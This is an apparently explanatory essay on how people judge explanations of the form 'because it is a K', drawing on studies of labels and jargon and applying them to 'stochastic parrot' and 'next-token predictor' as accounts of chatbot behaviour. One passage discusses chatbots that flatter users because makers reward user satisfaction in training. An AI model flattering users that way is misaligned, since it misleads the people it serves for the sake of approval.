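If a kind name stands in for a cause, the listener still has to work out where that cause lies. Gelman, Cimpian and Roberts argued in 2018 that it lies within the members, and that in "it flies because it is a bird" the word "bird" is a placeholder for unspecified inner features. In *Structural thinking about social categories*, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020) ran three studies with 281 adults to test the hypothesis that people also accept formal explanations when the cause is a stable constraint acting on the members from outside, such as social barriers that keep immigrants in poorly paid jobs.

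In the first study, 77 participants read about the Borunians, an imaginary group of immigrants in the imaginary country of Kemi. They learned 18 facts about Borunians, of three types:

| Type of property | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Due to the group's identity | Borunians have a special tattoo on one arm, because their traditions form part of who they are. |
| Due to outside constraints | Borunians hold mostly poorly paid jobs, because the law bars them from better-paid ones if equally qualified citizens apply. |
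| Incidental | Borunians barbecue all year round, so they buy a lot of charcoal. |

The researchers chose properties that other people had judged about equally common, at 82% to 84% of Borunians on average for each type. Some participants rated explanations such as "because he is a Borunian", and found them just as good for properties due to outside constraints as for properties due to identity, and better for both than for incidental ones. Others rated definitions, and found "a Borunian is a person who holds a poorly paid job" worse than a definition that cited part of the group's identity. The rest imagined Borunians without the property, and were more willing to call them true Borunians when the missing property was due to outside constraints.

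Children make similar judgments about formal explanations. Vasilyeva, Gopnik and Lombrozo (2018), in *The Development of Structural Thinking About Social Categories*, told 156 children and adults about a school where girls mostly play Yellow-Ball. Each girl throws a pebble towards a yellow bucket and a green one, and where it lands determines which game she plays. Some participants heard that the yellow bucket in the girls' classroom was much larger than the green one. Others heard that the buckets were the same size, which suggested that the girls preferred Yellow-Ball. Participants of all ages accepted the explanation "because she is a girl" equally in both versions. The researchers suggest that "girl" can name either the group or the position the group occupies.

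So listeners can't tell from a formal explanation alone which type of cause the speaker has in mind, and they may guess wrongly. In Vasilyeva and Lombrozo's second study, 47 people rated possible meanings of generics such as "Borunians have babies with low birthweight". They favoured the meaning based on an internal cause after reading about a heritable predisposition, and the one based on an external cause after reading that Borunians could not get standard health insurance. When given no explanation, they favoured the internal cause.

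The two readings also lead to different predictions. In the third study, 157 people judged how likely various individuals were to have a Borunian property. One was Nuvo, a Borunian who had left Kemi long ago for a country with a completely different social system. People were less confident that Nuvo had the property if they had read that Kemi's rules or conditions caused it than if they had read that something about Borunians caused it. The results were less clear for a non-Borunian child whom Borunians in Kemi had secretly adopted.

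"It flatters because it is a chatbot" can be read in the same two ways. The speaker may mean that the network's parameters, after post-training, give agreeable answers a high probability. Or the speaker may mean the incentives of the chatbot's makers. Companies reward user satisfaction during training, and if users like to hear that they are right, any chatbot in that position will come under pressure to flatter them. Both can be true, because the incentives shape the network through training. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo likewise expect that people often combine internal and external causes.

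The readings still differ in practice. Suppose a charity with no interest in pleasing users took over a chatbot that flatters. The network would keep flattering until someone retrained it, but the charity's next chatbot might not. Similar incentives may also lead a salesperson on commission to flatter customers. If listeners favour the inner reading here, as they did with the Borunians, they will tend to blame the technology and overlook its makers. This is a conjecture, since the studies were about social groups, and Vasilyeva and Lombrozo say that researchers still need to study such reasoning in other domains.

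### Four checks on a formal explanation

These arguments suggest four checks for any claim of the form "it has property P because it is a K". None of the philosophers or psychologists above proposes all four together.

1. The label is informative: P is not part of the definition of K.
2. There is a route from the kind to the property: some derivation or mechanism leads from being a K to having P.
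3. The kind is wide enough: K is the widest kind that carries P. If things that are not Ks have P for the same reason, K is too narrow.
4. The claim does not try to explain a difference between members: if some Ks have P and others do not, being a K cannot explain why.

The angles of a triangle provide the clearest example. "This figure has three angles because it is a triangle" fails the first check, since having three angles is what the word means. It resembles the explanation given by a character in Molière, who says a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". "Its angles add up to 180° because it is a triangle" passes, because the definition of a triangle as a flat figure with three straight sides does not mention the sum.

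The sum of a triangle's angles follows from the definition by a short proof. Suppose a line runs through the top corner, parallel to the base. The angle between this line and the left side equals the angle at the bottom left, and the angle between the line and the right side equals the angle at the bottom right. These two angles and the one at the top together form a straight angle, so the sum is 180°. The second check allows a derivation as well as a mechanism because proofs like this one don't involve causes.

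The proof also shows how broad the kind should be. "Because it is an isosceles triangle" would be too narrow, since the proof doesn't depend on two sides being equal. Being a triangle explains the sum of the angles, but not why one triangle has a right angle and another does not.

Being a barn is a much worse explanation of why a barn is red. Red is not part of the definition of a barn, so the claim passes the first check, but storing hay or sheltering cattle does not turn a building red. A common historical account is that farmers used red paint because it was cheap. If so, the mechanism starts with the price of paint. Sheds and fences that farmers painted red to save money are red for the same reason, so "barn" is too narrow. Being a barn also cannot explain why one farmer's barn is red and the next farmer's is white. It may still contribute, because a large building takes a lot of paint,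 which gives its owner a reason to buy a cheap one.

Barking is a more typical case. A dog that never barks is still a dog, so the label is informative. There is also a mechanism, because dogs inherit a body and nervous system that make barking possible and likely. Lavin imagines someone asking why all these dogs with collars are barking. "Dogs with collars" is too narrow a kind, because dogs without collars bark for the same reason. Even "dog" may be slightly too narrow, since wolves also bark, though less often, and probably because of the ancestry they share with dogs. Seals make a barking sound too, but they evolved it separately, so they are no reason to widen the kind.

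But if one dog barks all afternoon while the dog next door sleeps, being a dog can't explain the difference, so we have to look for something they don't share, such as breed, training or a passing cat. Similarly, being a dog explains why dogs normally have four legs, but we need to mention the accident to explain why a dog that lost a leg has three.

When members of a kind differ, a narrower kind sometimes explains a difference that the wider one cannot. Lavin's example is the death of large numbers of evergreens in the Sierra Nevada. The bark beetles responsible attack pines but not cedars, so being a pine explains why one tree died and the cedar beside it lived. Being an evergreen does not explain this, because both trees are evergreens. Nor does being a pine explain why one pine died and another survived. For that we would need to know more about the two trees, such as whether the beetles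 reached both.

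## How a name can satisfy without informing, with "stochastic parrot" as the example

In Molière's play *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), one of the doctors examining a candidate for their profession asks him why opium makes people sleep. The candidate answers that opium contains a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to dull the senses, and the chorus cheers. The joke is that a "dormitive virtue" seems to be just the power to make people sleep, so the candidate has only repeated the question in grander words.

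*The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) suggests that the candidate's answer may be less empty than it looks. The medieval scholars Molière mocked believed that terms like this one referred to a particular power inside the thing. On that reading, the candidate claims that something in the opium brings on sleep, which rules out other explanations, such as that the patients were already exhausted or dozed off because they expected to. The claim is also true, since opium contains morphine, which acts on receptors in the brain. The candidate knew nothing about morphine, so he could only say that the cause was something in the opium.

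### What an invented name adds

Giffin and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 160 American adults, to test whether a name alone makes an explanation more satisfying. Each participant read one of four short stories about a person who behaves oddly. In one, a co-worker jokes that Randy should take an expensive painting from the office because nobody else looks at it, and Randy takes it. Some participants then read that Randy did this because he has a tendency to imitate other people and obey commands. Others read the same explanation with a name added, in which Randy had "Depathapy, a tendency to" do these things. The researchers had made up the name and used it in all four stories, so it added no information about Randy's behaviour.

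Participants rated the explanation from 1 (not at all satisfying) to 7 (very satisfying). The second and third experiments changed how both versions described the person's problem. The ratings below are averages over all four stories.

| Experiment | Description of the problem | Mean rating with the name | Mean rating without the name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A tendency to behave in this way | 4.40 | 3.40 |
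| 2 | A condition whose definition is this tendency | 4.39 | 3.58 |
| 3 | A condition that causes this tendency | 4.08 | 3.74 |

In the first experiment, a meaningless word raised the rating by one point. A name also raised it in the second, even though the word "condition" might already suggest a recognised disorder. In the third, where everyone read that the condition causes the tendency, the name made no statistically reliable difference.

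Giffin and colleagues conclude that people take a name as a sign that there is some underlying cause, even if they don't know what it is. If the explanation already mentions a cause, the name adds little. Other answers fit this interpretation. In the first experiment, averaged over the four stories, people who had seen the name agreed more strongly that everyone with the same problem shares a common cause (4.21 against 3.73) and blamed the person in the story less (4.55 against 5.40).

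The 3.74 is probably a misprint. Giffin and colleagues report that mentioning a cause made the unnamed explanation 0.41 standard deviations more satisfying than it was in the second experiment. That is about 0.76 points, which would put the rating near 4.34. Their comparison of the name's effect in the two experiments also fits the higher figure. If the higher figure is right, mentioning a cause raised satisfaction about as much as adding a name did, which makes the conclusion stronger than the table suggests.

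A replication casts some doubt on the hidden-cause explanation. Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022), in a paper also called *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, repeated the first experiment in Russian with 314 people. The name again made the explanation more satisfying, but it did not make people more likely to believe in a common cause. In a follow-up, 133 students read one of the stories and, a week later, wrote down what they remembered. Only 5 of the 68 who had seen the name recalled it. Yet 72% of that group described the behaviour as an illness, sometimes naming a real one such as kleptomania, compared with 25% of the other students.

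The Russian team suggests that a medical-sounding word leads people to classify the behaviour as an illness and apply what they know about illnesses to it. This is compatible with the first account, since people know that illnesses have causes. But on this account, a name's effect depends on what it reminds the listener of. "Next-token predictor" might remind someone of the word suggestions on a phone, which are often wrong. That person could find the term a satisfying explanation of a chatbot's error without knowing anything about how the chatbot works.

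### Hidden tautologies

Any reader could see that the Depathapy explanation was circular because the definition appeared next to the name. Real words usually appear without their definitions, which makes the circularity harder to notice. *Tautological formal explanations* (Aslanov and Guerra, 2023) gives the example "alcohol promotes cancer because it is a carcinogen". A carcinogen is by definition something that promotes cancer, so this is a hidden tautology, an explanation whose label already contains the property it is meant to explain.

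They wrote 24 sets of explanations on topics from biology, chemistry, linguistics and the social sciences, each with an open tautology, a hidden tautology and a real explanation. Participants saw one version from each set and rated it from 1 to 7. The researchers recruited 50 students in Chile and 51 in Russia, and analysed the answers of 48 from each country. The ratings below are their statistical estimates.

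| Version | Example | Chile | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open tautology | Alcohol promotes cancer because it is a substance that promotes cancer. | 3.23 | 2.67 |
| Hidden tautology | Alcohol promotes cancer because it is a carcinogen. | 4.11 | 4.54 |
| Real explanation | Alcohol promotes cancer because its metabolic products damage cell DNA. | 5.51 | 5.52 |

Students in both countries ranked the explanations in the same order, and each difference was statistically reliable. The Chilean students rated the hidden tautology 0.88 points above the open one and 1.40 below the real explanation. The Russian students rated it 1.87 above and 0.98 below. So a label that adds nothing logically can raise an explanation's rating about halfway from that of an open tautology to that of a real explanation.

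Aslanov and Guerra tested whether knowing what a label like "carcinogen" means helps people see through the hidden tautology. After participants rated the explanations, the researchers asked them to pick the correct definition of each label from three options. They found no reliable difference between people who knew a label's definition and people who didn't, and concluded that the appeal of these explanations does not depend on prior knowledge.

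The study was too small to support that conclusion. The researchers ran simulations that assumed the true difference was as large as the one they observed, and estimated only about a 10% chance of detecting it. Even with 100 participants per country, the chance would have been 24% in Chile and 14% in Russia. Aslanov and Guerra take this to mean that any effect is probably too small to matter. But a small sample can also produce a small observed difference by luck, and a simulation based on that difference will repeat the error. The researchers also acknowledge a weakness in the definitions test. Someone who thinks a polyglot is a trained linguist picks the wrong definition, but may still expect a polyglot to speak many languages.

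It is still worth knowing that alcohol is a carcinogen. Researchers had to discover this, and a person who learns it may decide to drink less. The statement is empty only when someone uses it to explain why alcohol promotes cancer.

### How technical words cover a gap

Labels like "carcinogen" are also technical terms, and technical terms can make a poor explanation more satisfying even when they don't name a category. Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*. One question was why some candy gives off light when crushed. A circular answer only repeated that crushing candy can produce light. Another version added that charged leptons collide and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves.

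Adding jargon of this kind raised average satisfaction with circular explanations from 2.81 to 3.49. It had no effect on satisfaction with complete explanations, which described each step from the crushing of the sugar to the visible light. Replacing ordinary words with jargon in a complete explanation lowered satisfaction.

Cruz and Lombrozo argue that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar words fill it. In support of this, participants reported fewer gaps in a circular explanation when it contained jargon, and this accounted for much of the increase in their satisfaction. In two experiments, even invented terms such as "dryholysis" made circular explanations more satisfying.

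They also found that the effect weakened after participants had tried to explain a phenomenon themselves. Their satisfaction with a circular explanation that contained jargon dropped by 0.42 points, while their satisfaction with circular explanations without jargon rose slightly. A follow-up question that required the missing information also reduced the advantage of jargon. Trying to explain how predicting tokens leads to a false title could likewise make people less satisfied with "it invented the title because it is a next-token predictor", because they would find out whether they know how it happens.

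### Names that a community uses

A name may also satisfy because other people use it. Babak Hemmatian and Steven Sloman found in 2018 that people think better of an explanation when its label is entrenched (accepted and used by a community), even if the label conveys no real information. They suggested that when a label is in common use, people assume somebody in the community knows more about the matter.

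Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman (2020), in *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value*, tested this with medical diagnoses. In one story, a psychiatrist asks two colleagues why his patient has unfounded worries about parasites. One replies, "Because he has perreptophobia." Some participants read that mental health experts had accepted this name. Others read that the two colleagues had found no record of such a condition and had made up the name. Both groups read that nothing else is known about perreptophobia, yet people thought the reply answered the question better when experts had accepted the name.

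In a second experiment, with 360 people, some participants read that a set of symptoms occurred together by accident and had no common cause. They still rated the established name as the better explanation. The name even made them more inclined to believe in a common cause, although they had acknowledged reading that there was none.

Hemmatian and colleagues report that mental health professionals tended to find all uninformative explanations unsatisfactory but still preferred those with established names. Unlike the lay participants, the professionals lost this preference when something drew their attention to the difference between established and new names.

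Every participant in these studies saw a name, so the presence of a name cannot explain the difference. Still, the community and hidden-cause explanations fit together well. People may reason that a profession would not keep using a word for a condition unless there was a real cause behind it. This assumption is usually sensible, but it fails when the community knows no more than the listener.

Which community uses the name also matters. Molnar and Sloman (2025), in *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, ran four experiments with American partisans. Participants rated a circular explanation as more informative when either political party used its label than when no community did. They were also more persuaded when their own party used the label.

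"Next-token predictor" is an entrenched label, and the engineers who use it know how these systems produce text. A listener who trusts them has good reason to believe that there is a mechanism behind the name, though that mechanism may not explain a particular error. The partisan result may be more relevant to "stochastic parrot", which people often use to criticize language models. If attitudes to AI affect how people judge explanations in the same way political loyalty does, critics will find an explanation that uses the term more convincing than enthusiasts do, even when both groups have the same information.

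### An experiment that would test this for chatbots

These experiments on names and jargon concern human behaviour, illnesses, substances and natural phenomena. None of them tests an explanation of what an AI system does, so it is a guess that the results carry over. An experiment could settle the matter by combining their methods. Participants would read that someone asked a chatbot for the title of a dissertation and that the chatbot gave a title that does not exist. Each would then rate one answer to the question of why this happened:

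| Type of answer | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Open tautology | It has a tendency to give false titles. |
| Invented name | It is a lumetic system, a system with a tendency to give false titles. |
| Real category | It is a next-token predictor. |
| Mechanism | It builds a title from likely words, and likely words can add up to a title that does not exist. |

Comparing the invented name with the open tautology would show how much a name alone adds. Comparing the real category with the mechanism would show how close the usual explanation comes to a causal one.

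Another group should read that the chatbot gave the correct title, with the same explanation, "because it is a next-token predictor." The chatbot predicts tokens whether it is right or wrong. If people found the explanation satisfying for errors but not for correct answers, that would suggest they hear "next-token predictor" as a name for something that makes things up. If they found it equally satisfying for both, they would be accepting an explanation that does not distinguish a false title from a true one.

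Participants should also say in their own words what a next-token predictor is, which avoids the problem with multiple-choice definitions. Then they could try to explain the error themselves and rate the original answer again, as in Cruz and Lombrozo's study. If the ratings varied as much as they did in the Depathapy experiments, the researchers would need about 55 people per answer to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, and about 220 for a half-point difference.

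### What "stochastic parrot" means

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a warning about the risks of ever larger language models. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They define a language model as a stochastic parrot, a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using information about how likely the words are to go together but "without any reference to meaning".

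The metaphor is partly about the people who read the text. Bender and colleagues argue that we understand one another by working out what the other person believes and intends, and that we do the same with a machine's text out of habit, so we supply the coherence we see in it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Tech Brew in 2021 that the metaphor is about not being fooled in this way, and about considering which patterns from the training data we want a machine to reproduce.

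Misplaced trust in fluent text can do serious harm. Bender and colleagues describe a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Translation software turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him because they took the translation as evidence of what he meant.

The term has a clear use as a warning, but it does much worse as an explanation of why a chatbot lacks understanding. "It does not understand what it writes because it is a stochastic parrot" is a hidden tautology, because a stochastic parrot is by definition a system that works without reference to meaning. The explanation fails the first of the four checks, that the label be informative, for the same reason as "alcohol promotes cancer because it is a carcinogen". A person who doubts that the chatbot lacks understanding will also doubt that it is a stochastic parrot, so the explanation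 gives them no reason to change their mind.

The label is more informative about other properties. Suppose a chatbot produces an insulting stereotype and someone says that it did so because it is a stochastic parrot. The definition does not mention stereotypes, and the kind helps explain the property, since a system that recombines its training text will tend to reproduce the prejudices in that text. But the kind is too narrow. Bender and colleagues point out that software for sorting texts, which does not write anything, can also pick up prejudices from its training data.

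People who use the term can reply that it is short for an argument. That is a fair description of the 2021 paper, which, before it introduces the parrot, argues that language models do not understand language. The paper gives two reasons, one of them experimental. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a test of whether BERT, a Google language model from 2018, could follow an argument. BERT did surprisingly well until researchers added altered versions of the questions, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer. Its performance then fell to chance.

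This is good evidence that BERT had not followed the arguments, but it can't show that later, much larger models would fail in the same way. To draw a conclusion about all language models, Bender and colleagues need their other reason, Bender and Koller's theoretical argument that no system can learn meaning from form alone.

### The octopus argument

By "form", Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file or movements of the mouth. Meaning connects form to something outside language. They define it as a relation M between the set of expressions E and the set of communicative intents I, the things people want to achieve by speaking:

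M ⊆ E × I

The relation consists of pairs (e, i), where someone can use the expression e to convey the intent i. For example, e might be "Open the window!" and i the speaker's wish that the listener open a particular window. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. The argument is then short:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only expressions.
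3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information for a system to learn what they relate to.
4. So a system that trains only on form cannot learn meaning.

The argument depends most on its third step, which Bender and Koller support with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict B's replies. O then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

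As long as they chat about everyday matters, A may notice nothing. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and could not build the catapult. But B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A is satisfied because she assumes a person wrote it.

Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks for help making a weapon. O has no stock reply that will work here. Bender and Koller tried a similar question on GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

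Bender and Koller make a bolder claim than John Searle did in his Chinese Room argument of 1980. Searle imagined a person who follows rules to answer questions in Chinese without knowing the language, and assumed that the answers could be as good as a native speaker's. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form would eventually fail a sensitive enough test, which makes their argument easier to check against what models do. Today's chatbots usually give usable advice about bears, so GPT-2's failure to do so no longer supports the argument. Defenders can say that the internet contains a great deal of advice about bears, and that a system trained only on form would still fail a harder test.

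### Replies to the argument

The main reply is that form contains more information about the world than the third step allows. The properties of coconuts affect how people write about them, so the patterns in people's messages partly reflect those properties. Bender and Koller also say that whatever O learns reflects the intents of A and B and the meaning relation, so the disagreement is over whether such a reflection is enough.

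For example, someone who had never visited a country could use a text listing the distance between every pair of its towns to draw an accurate map, except that the map might be rotated or mirrored. The reader could then answer new questions, such as which town lies between two others. But a reader set down in one of the towns, with no signs in sight, could not tell from the text which town it was. Bender and Koller would say that meaning requires the link between names and places that this reader lacks. Their opponents would say that someone who can draw the map already knows much of what the text means.

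According to Grzankowski and colleagues, much of this debate depends on whether distributional semantics, the view that a word's meaning lies in the pattern of contexts in which it occurs, is a viable theory of meaning. On this view, O can learn at least part of what "coconut" means by observing that it appears in the same kinds of sentences as "mango", whereas on Bender and Koller's definition O learns only that the two words are used in similar ways. More observations of O's behaviour may not settle the debate, because the two sides disagree about what counts as knowing a meaning.

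Another reply accepts the argument but denies that it applies to current chatbots. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text, whereas developers also put chatbots through post-training. In their second thought experiment, Bender and Koller take the meaning of a Java program to be the way it turns inputs into outputs, and imagine a model that trains on Java code without a compiler or any examples of what the programs do. But a model whose developers reward it for writing programs that pass tests does receive information about what programs do. So the argument does not rule out that such a model learns the meaning of programs in Bender and Koller's own sense.

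It is harder to say whether post-training supplies what is missing for English. People's ratings of answers depend on what they wanted from the chatbot, so the ratings carry some information about their intents. But that information is limited, and ratings do not show the model the things that words refer to, such as coconuts. Bender and colleagues also argued in 2021 that steering a model's output towards a certain style or topic does not give the model a communicative intent. They proposed asking instead whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This test of responsibility does not settle whether a system connects words to the world, however, since it could in principle do so without anyone being accountable for its statements.

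*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, notes that the claim has caused debate and sometimes confusion. Whoever is right, "it does not understand because its developers trained it only on form" is a better explanation than "it does not understand because it is a stochastic parrot". Being trained only on form is not part of what it means to lack understanding, and an opponent can dispute either that the model was trained that way or that such training prevents understanding. The parrot label combines the reason and the conclusion, so a listener may accept both without noticing that there was an argument.

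In January 2026, Bender and Inie wrote in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that AI does not answer questions, make mistakes or make up facts. They think that describing it in human terms can hide the limitations of what they call probabilistic automation systems. On this view, the explanation "it made that up because it is a stochastic parrot" is wrong to say that the system made something up, since only something that can also tell the truth can do that.

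Bender (2026), also published that month, in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. If that is correct, "because it is AI" is a poor explanation of almost anything, much as "because it is jade" is a poor explanation of a property that only one of the two minerals called jade has.

### Why a parrot is not the same as a predictor

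People often use "stochastic parrot" and "next-token predictor" interchangeably, but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that they are different claims. The first is that a chatbot does not know what its words mean, while the second is about how it produces text or how it learned to. Real parrots show that one can be true without the other, since they mimic sounds and do not predict words.

The categories "stochastic parrot" and "next-token predictor" also cover different systems. Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system trained to predict missing text from the words before it or from the words on both sides. BERT learned in the second way, so their definition makes it a stochastic parrot, although its training task was not to predict the next token.

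To conclude that a token predictor is a stochastic parrot, one must also assume that nothing that works by predicting tokens can be sensitive to meaning. This assumption is not obvious, and Grzankowski and colleagues think that a mechanism for predicting words could in principle use meaning. People who know each other well can often finish each other's sentences, partly because they understand what the other person is trying to say. Showing that a chatbot outputs only probabilities for the next token is therefore not enough to show that it is a stochastic parrot. Nor would proof that it understands what it writes show that it does anything other than predict tokens.

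## What "next-token predictor" classifies

"Next-token predictor" can describe what a system outputs, how it learned, or what it is for. A simple phone keyboard fits all three descriptions. It estimates the next word, its makers fitted it to existing text, and its purpose is to save people from typing that word. Most other systems fit only some of the descriptions, so two people who say "because it is a next-token predictor" may be giving different explanations.

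### The output sense

In the output sense, a next-token predictor is any system that takes the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next token. The definition does not specify how the system produces those probabilities.

An n-gram model gets its probabilities by counting phrases. Suppose "her doctoral" occurs 100 times in a collection of text, followed 60 times by "dissertation", 30 times by "thesis" and 10 times by "student". A model that counts three-word phrases then gives these words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after every "her doctoral", regardless of the earlier text. A freshly pretrained network and a post-trained chatbot calculate their probabilities from a much longer stretch of text, but they are next-token predictors too.

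So does a great deal else, because of a rule of probability called the chain rule. By definition, the probability of x₂ given x₁ is the probability of both together divided by the probability of x₁. Rearranging gives p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁). The same step works if we treat x₁ and x₂ as one block and add x₃, then treat all three as a block and add x₄, and so on up to the end of the text:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

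*Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) calls this factorisation the heart of next-token prediction. The factorisation assumes nothing about language or how the text was produced, and *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) notes that it holds for any joint distribution. It also works for any ordering of the tokens, so the same algebra would let a device write every text from the last token to the first.

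A chatbot's software uses the rule to get from next-token probabilities to whole answers, but the rule can also be used to get from whole answers to next-token probabilities. Suppose a pupil who often has to work out "17+25=" writes 42 in 80% of cases, 43 in 10% and 52 in 10%. If each digit is a token, the first token is 4 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. After a 4, the next token is 2 with probability 0.8 ÷ 0.9 and otherwise 3. After a 5, it is always 2. A device that draws digits using these probabilities will write 42 with probability 0.9 × (0.8 ÷ 0.9) = 0.8, just as the pupil does.

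*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, a set of course notes, proves that this always works. For any string of tokens s, let π(s) be the total probability of all texts that begin with s. The *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proof then defines the next-token probabilities, including one for a special token that ends the text:

p(x | s) = π(sx) / π(s)

p(end | s) = p(s) / π(s)

Multiplying these along a text cancels each π with the next and leaves the text's original probability. So a device can produce any distribution over finite texts one token at a time, and the output sense by itself excludes no behaviour.

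A perfect calculator is a next-token predictor, because given "17+25=" it assigns probability 1 to "4", then to "2", then to the end of the text. Even a device that guesses two digits at random is one, although it gives each digit a probability of 0.1 and writes 42 only once in a hundred tries. Being a next-token predictor in this sense can't explain why the calculator is always right or why the guesser is nearly always wrong, because neither property follows from belonging to the category.

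The calculator also shows that a system can write an answer from left to right without calculating it from left to right. It has to add the last digits, 7 and 5, before it can write the 4, because the 4 includes a carried 1.

In her column in The Argument, Kelsey Piper asks why language models can produce very unlikely words on request if they can only produce the likeliest one. This is consistent with the output sense, because an odd word is a probable continuation of a text that asks for one. But Piper is right that "likely" is easy to misunderstand here. It means likely given this text and this model's training, not common in general.

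The theorem establishes that the right probabilities exist, but not that a network of a given size can compute them or learn them from data. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) addresses this kind of question. The converse of the theorem is false, because the category also includes systems that don't define a probability distribution over finite texts. Suppose a device starts with "a". After each "a" it writes another "a" with probability 0.7, writes a "b" with probability 0.2, or stops with probability 0.1. After a "b" it writes "b" forever. Each list of probabilities adds up to 1, but the finite texts have a total probability of only 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or one third, because the other two thirds of the time the device never stops.

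### Systems that do not write from left to right

A diffusion language model produces a whole block of text by gradually removing noise from it. In a common version, the noise consists of blanks. During training, the network receives text with anywhere from a few to all of the tokens hidden, and it assigns probabilities to the possible tokens for each blank. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) compares this with BERT, which learned with a fixed share of the tokens hidden.

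To write an answer, the system starts with only blanks. The network assigns probabilities for every position at once, the software fills in several of them, and the network runs again on the partly completed text. In the sentence "The dissertation dates from 2001", the year might appear in the first round and "dissertation" in the third. The software can't safely fill in every blank at once, because it draws each token in a round independently. If two adjacent blanks could be "New York" or "Los Angeles", independent draws might produce "New Angeles".

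As people usually run it, such a system is not a next-token predictor. But if the software filled in only the leftmost blank each time, the same network would write from left to right and would be one. Chen makes the similar but more general point that one architecture can support different ways of generating, and that a complete system can combine them. So whether something is a next-token predictor in the output sense can depend on the software as well as the network. This makes diffusion models useful for testing whether a chatbot's errors come from writing one token after another.

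Energy-based models are another alternative. They give each complete text an energy score, and texts with lower energy are more probable. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes this as a fundamental departure from token-by-token generation. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* points out that any such model over sequences of tokens factorises exactly by the chain rule. These claims are compatible because the first is about how text is generated and the second is about the resulting probabilities.

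Calculating an energy-based model's next-token probabilities directly is usually infeasible, because it requires adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten tokens left, there are about 10⁴⁷ continuations. An ordinary language model avoids this sum because its network learns to estimate the result. An accurate probability for the next token therefore reflects everything that might follow it, even though the system outputs only that token.

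### The training sense

In the training sense, a next-token predictor is a system whose parameters were set by rewarding accurate prediction of the next token in existing text. A freshly pretrained model is the clearest example. The calculator and the random guesser don't qualify, because nobody fitted them to text. BERT and diffusion models come close, but they learned to predict hidden tokens in existing text, not specifically the next one.

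A phrase-counting model is a next-token predictor, even though its makers only count. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, the best probabilities for the word after "her doctoral" are the observed shares of each next word. If those shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, using them as the probabilities gives an average penalty of 0.90, whereas assigning one third to each word gives 1.10. Counting finds the minimum in one step, while a neural network approaches it gradually.

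Pretraining has a broader target than the name "next-token predictor" suggests. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the penalties for the separate tokens add up to the penalty for the whole text. If the three tokens in the answer "I don't know" have probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.95, their penalties are 2.30, 0.51 and 0.05. The total is 2.86, which is the penalty for the whole answer's probability of 0.057. Rewarding a high probability for each next token is therefore the same as rewarding a high probability for the entire text. Baptista and colleagues start from a training objective that compares whole sequences and derive the next-token version from it.

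Boris the Brave's blog post *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) describes a related effect inside the network. The network's calculations on one token also feed into its predictions for later ones, so training adjusts those calculations to improve predictions across the whole passage. This helps explain how a network could learn to represent things that don't help predict the very next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) investigates how such features arise.

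### Does a chatbot still qualify after post-training?

Part of post-training is next-token prediction too. In instruction tuning, developers train a model on instructions paired with good responses, typically using the same penalty as in pretraining and changing only the text. After this step, the model is still a next-token predictor in the training sense. Piper presents instruction tuning as a step beyond next-token prediction, which is a fair description of how the model's behaviour changes.

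Reinforcement learning differs from pretraining in what it rewards. Suppose the pretraining text includes a pupil's homework with the line "17+25=43". Pretraining rewards the model for giving "3" a high probability after the "4", because the pupil wrote 43. If developers then use reinforcement learning with a program that checks sums, the model writes its own answers, and the program rewards 42 but not 43. No existing text determines which token should come next. Boris the Brave argues that after this kind of training there is no meaningful sense in which the model is trying to predict any particular token.

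Garrin McGoldrick makes the same point with chess, in a passage that the Canadian blogger Stephen Downes (2026) quotes. (The blogger is not Stephen M. Downes, the philosopher who co-wrote the paper on next-token predictors.) One program predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. Another chooses the move most likely to win, and learns partly from games it generated itself. McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second program a next-move predictor.

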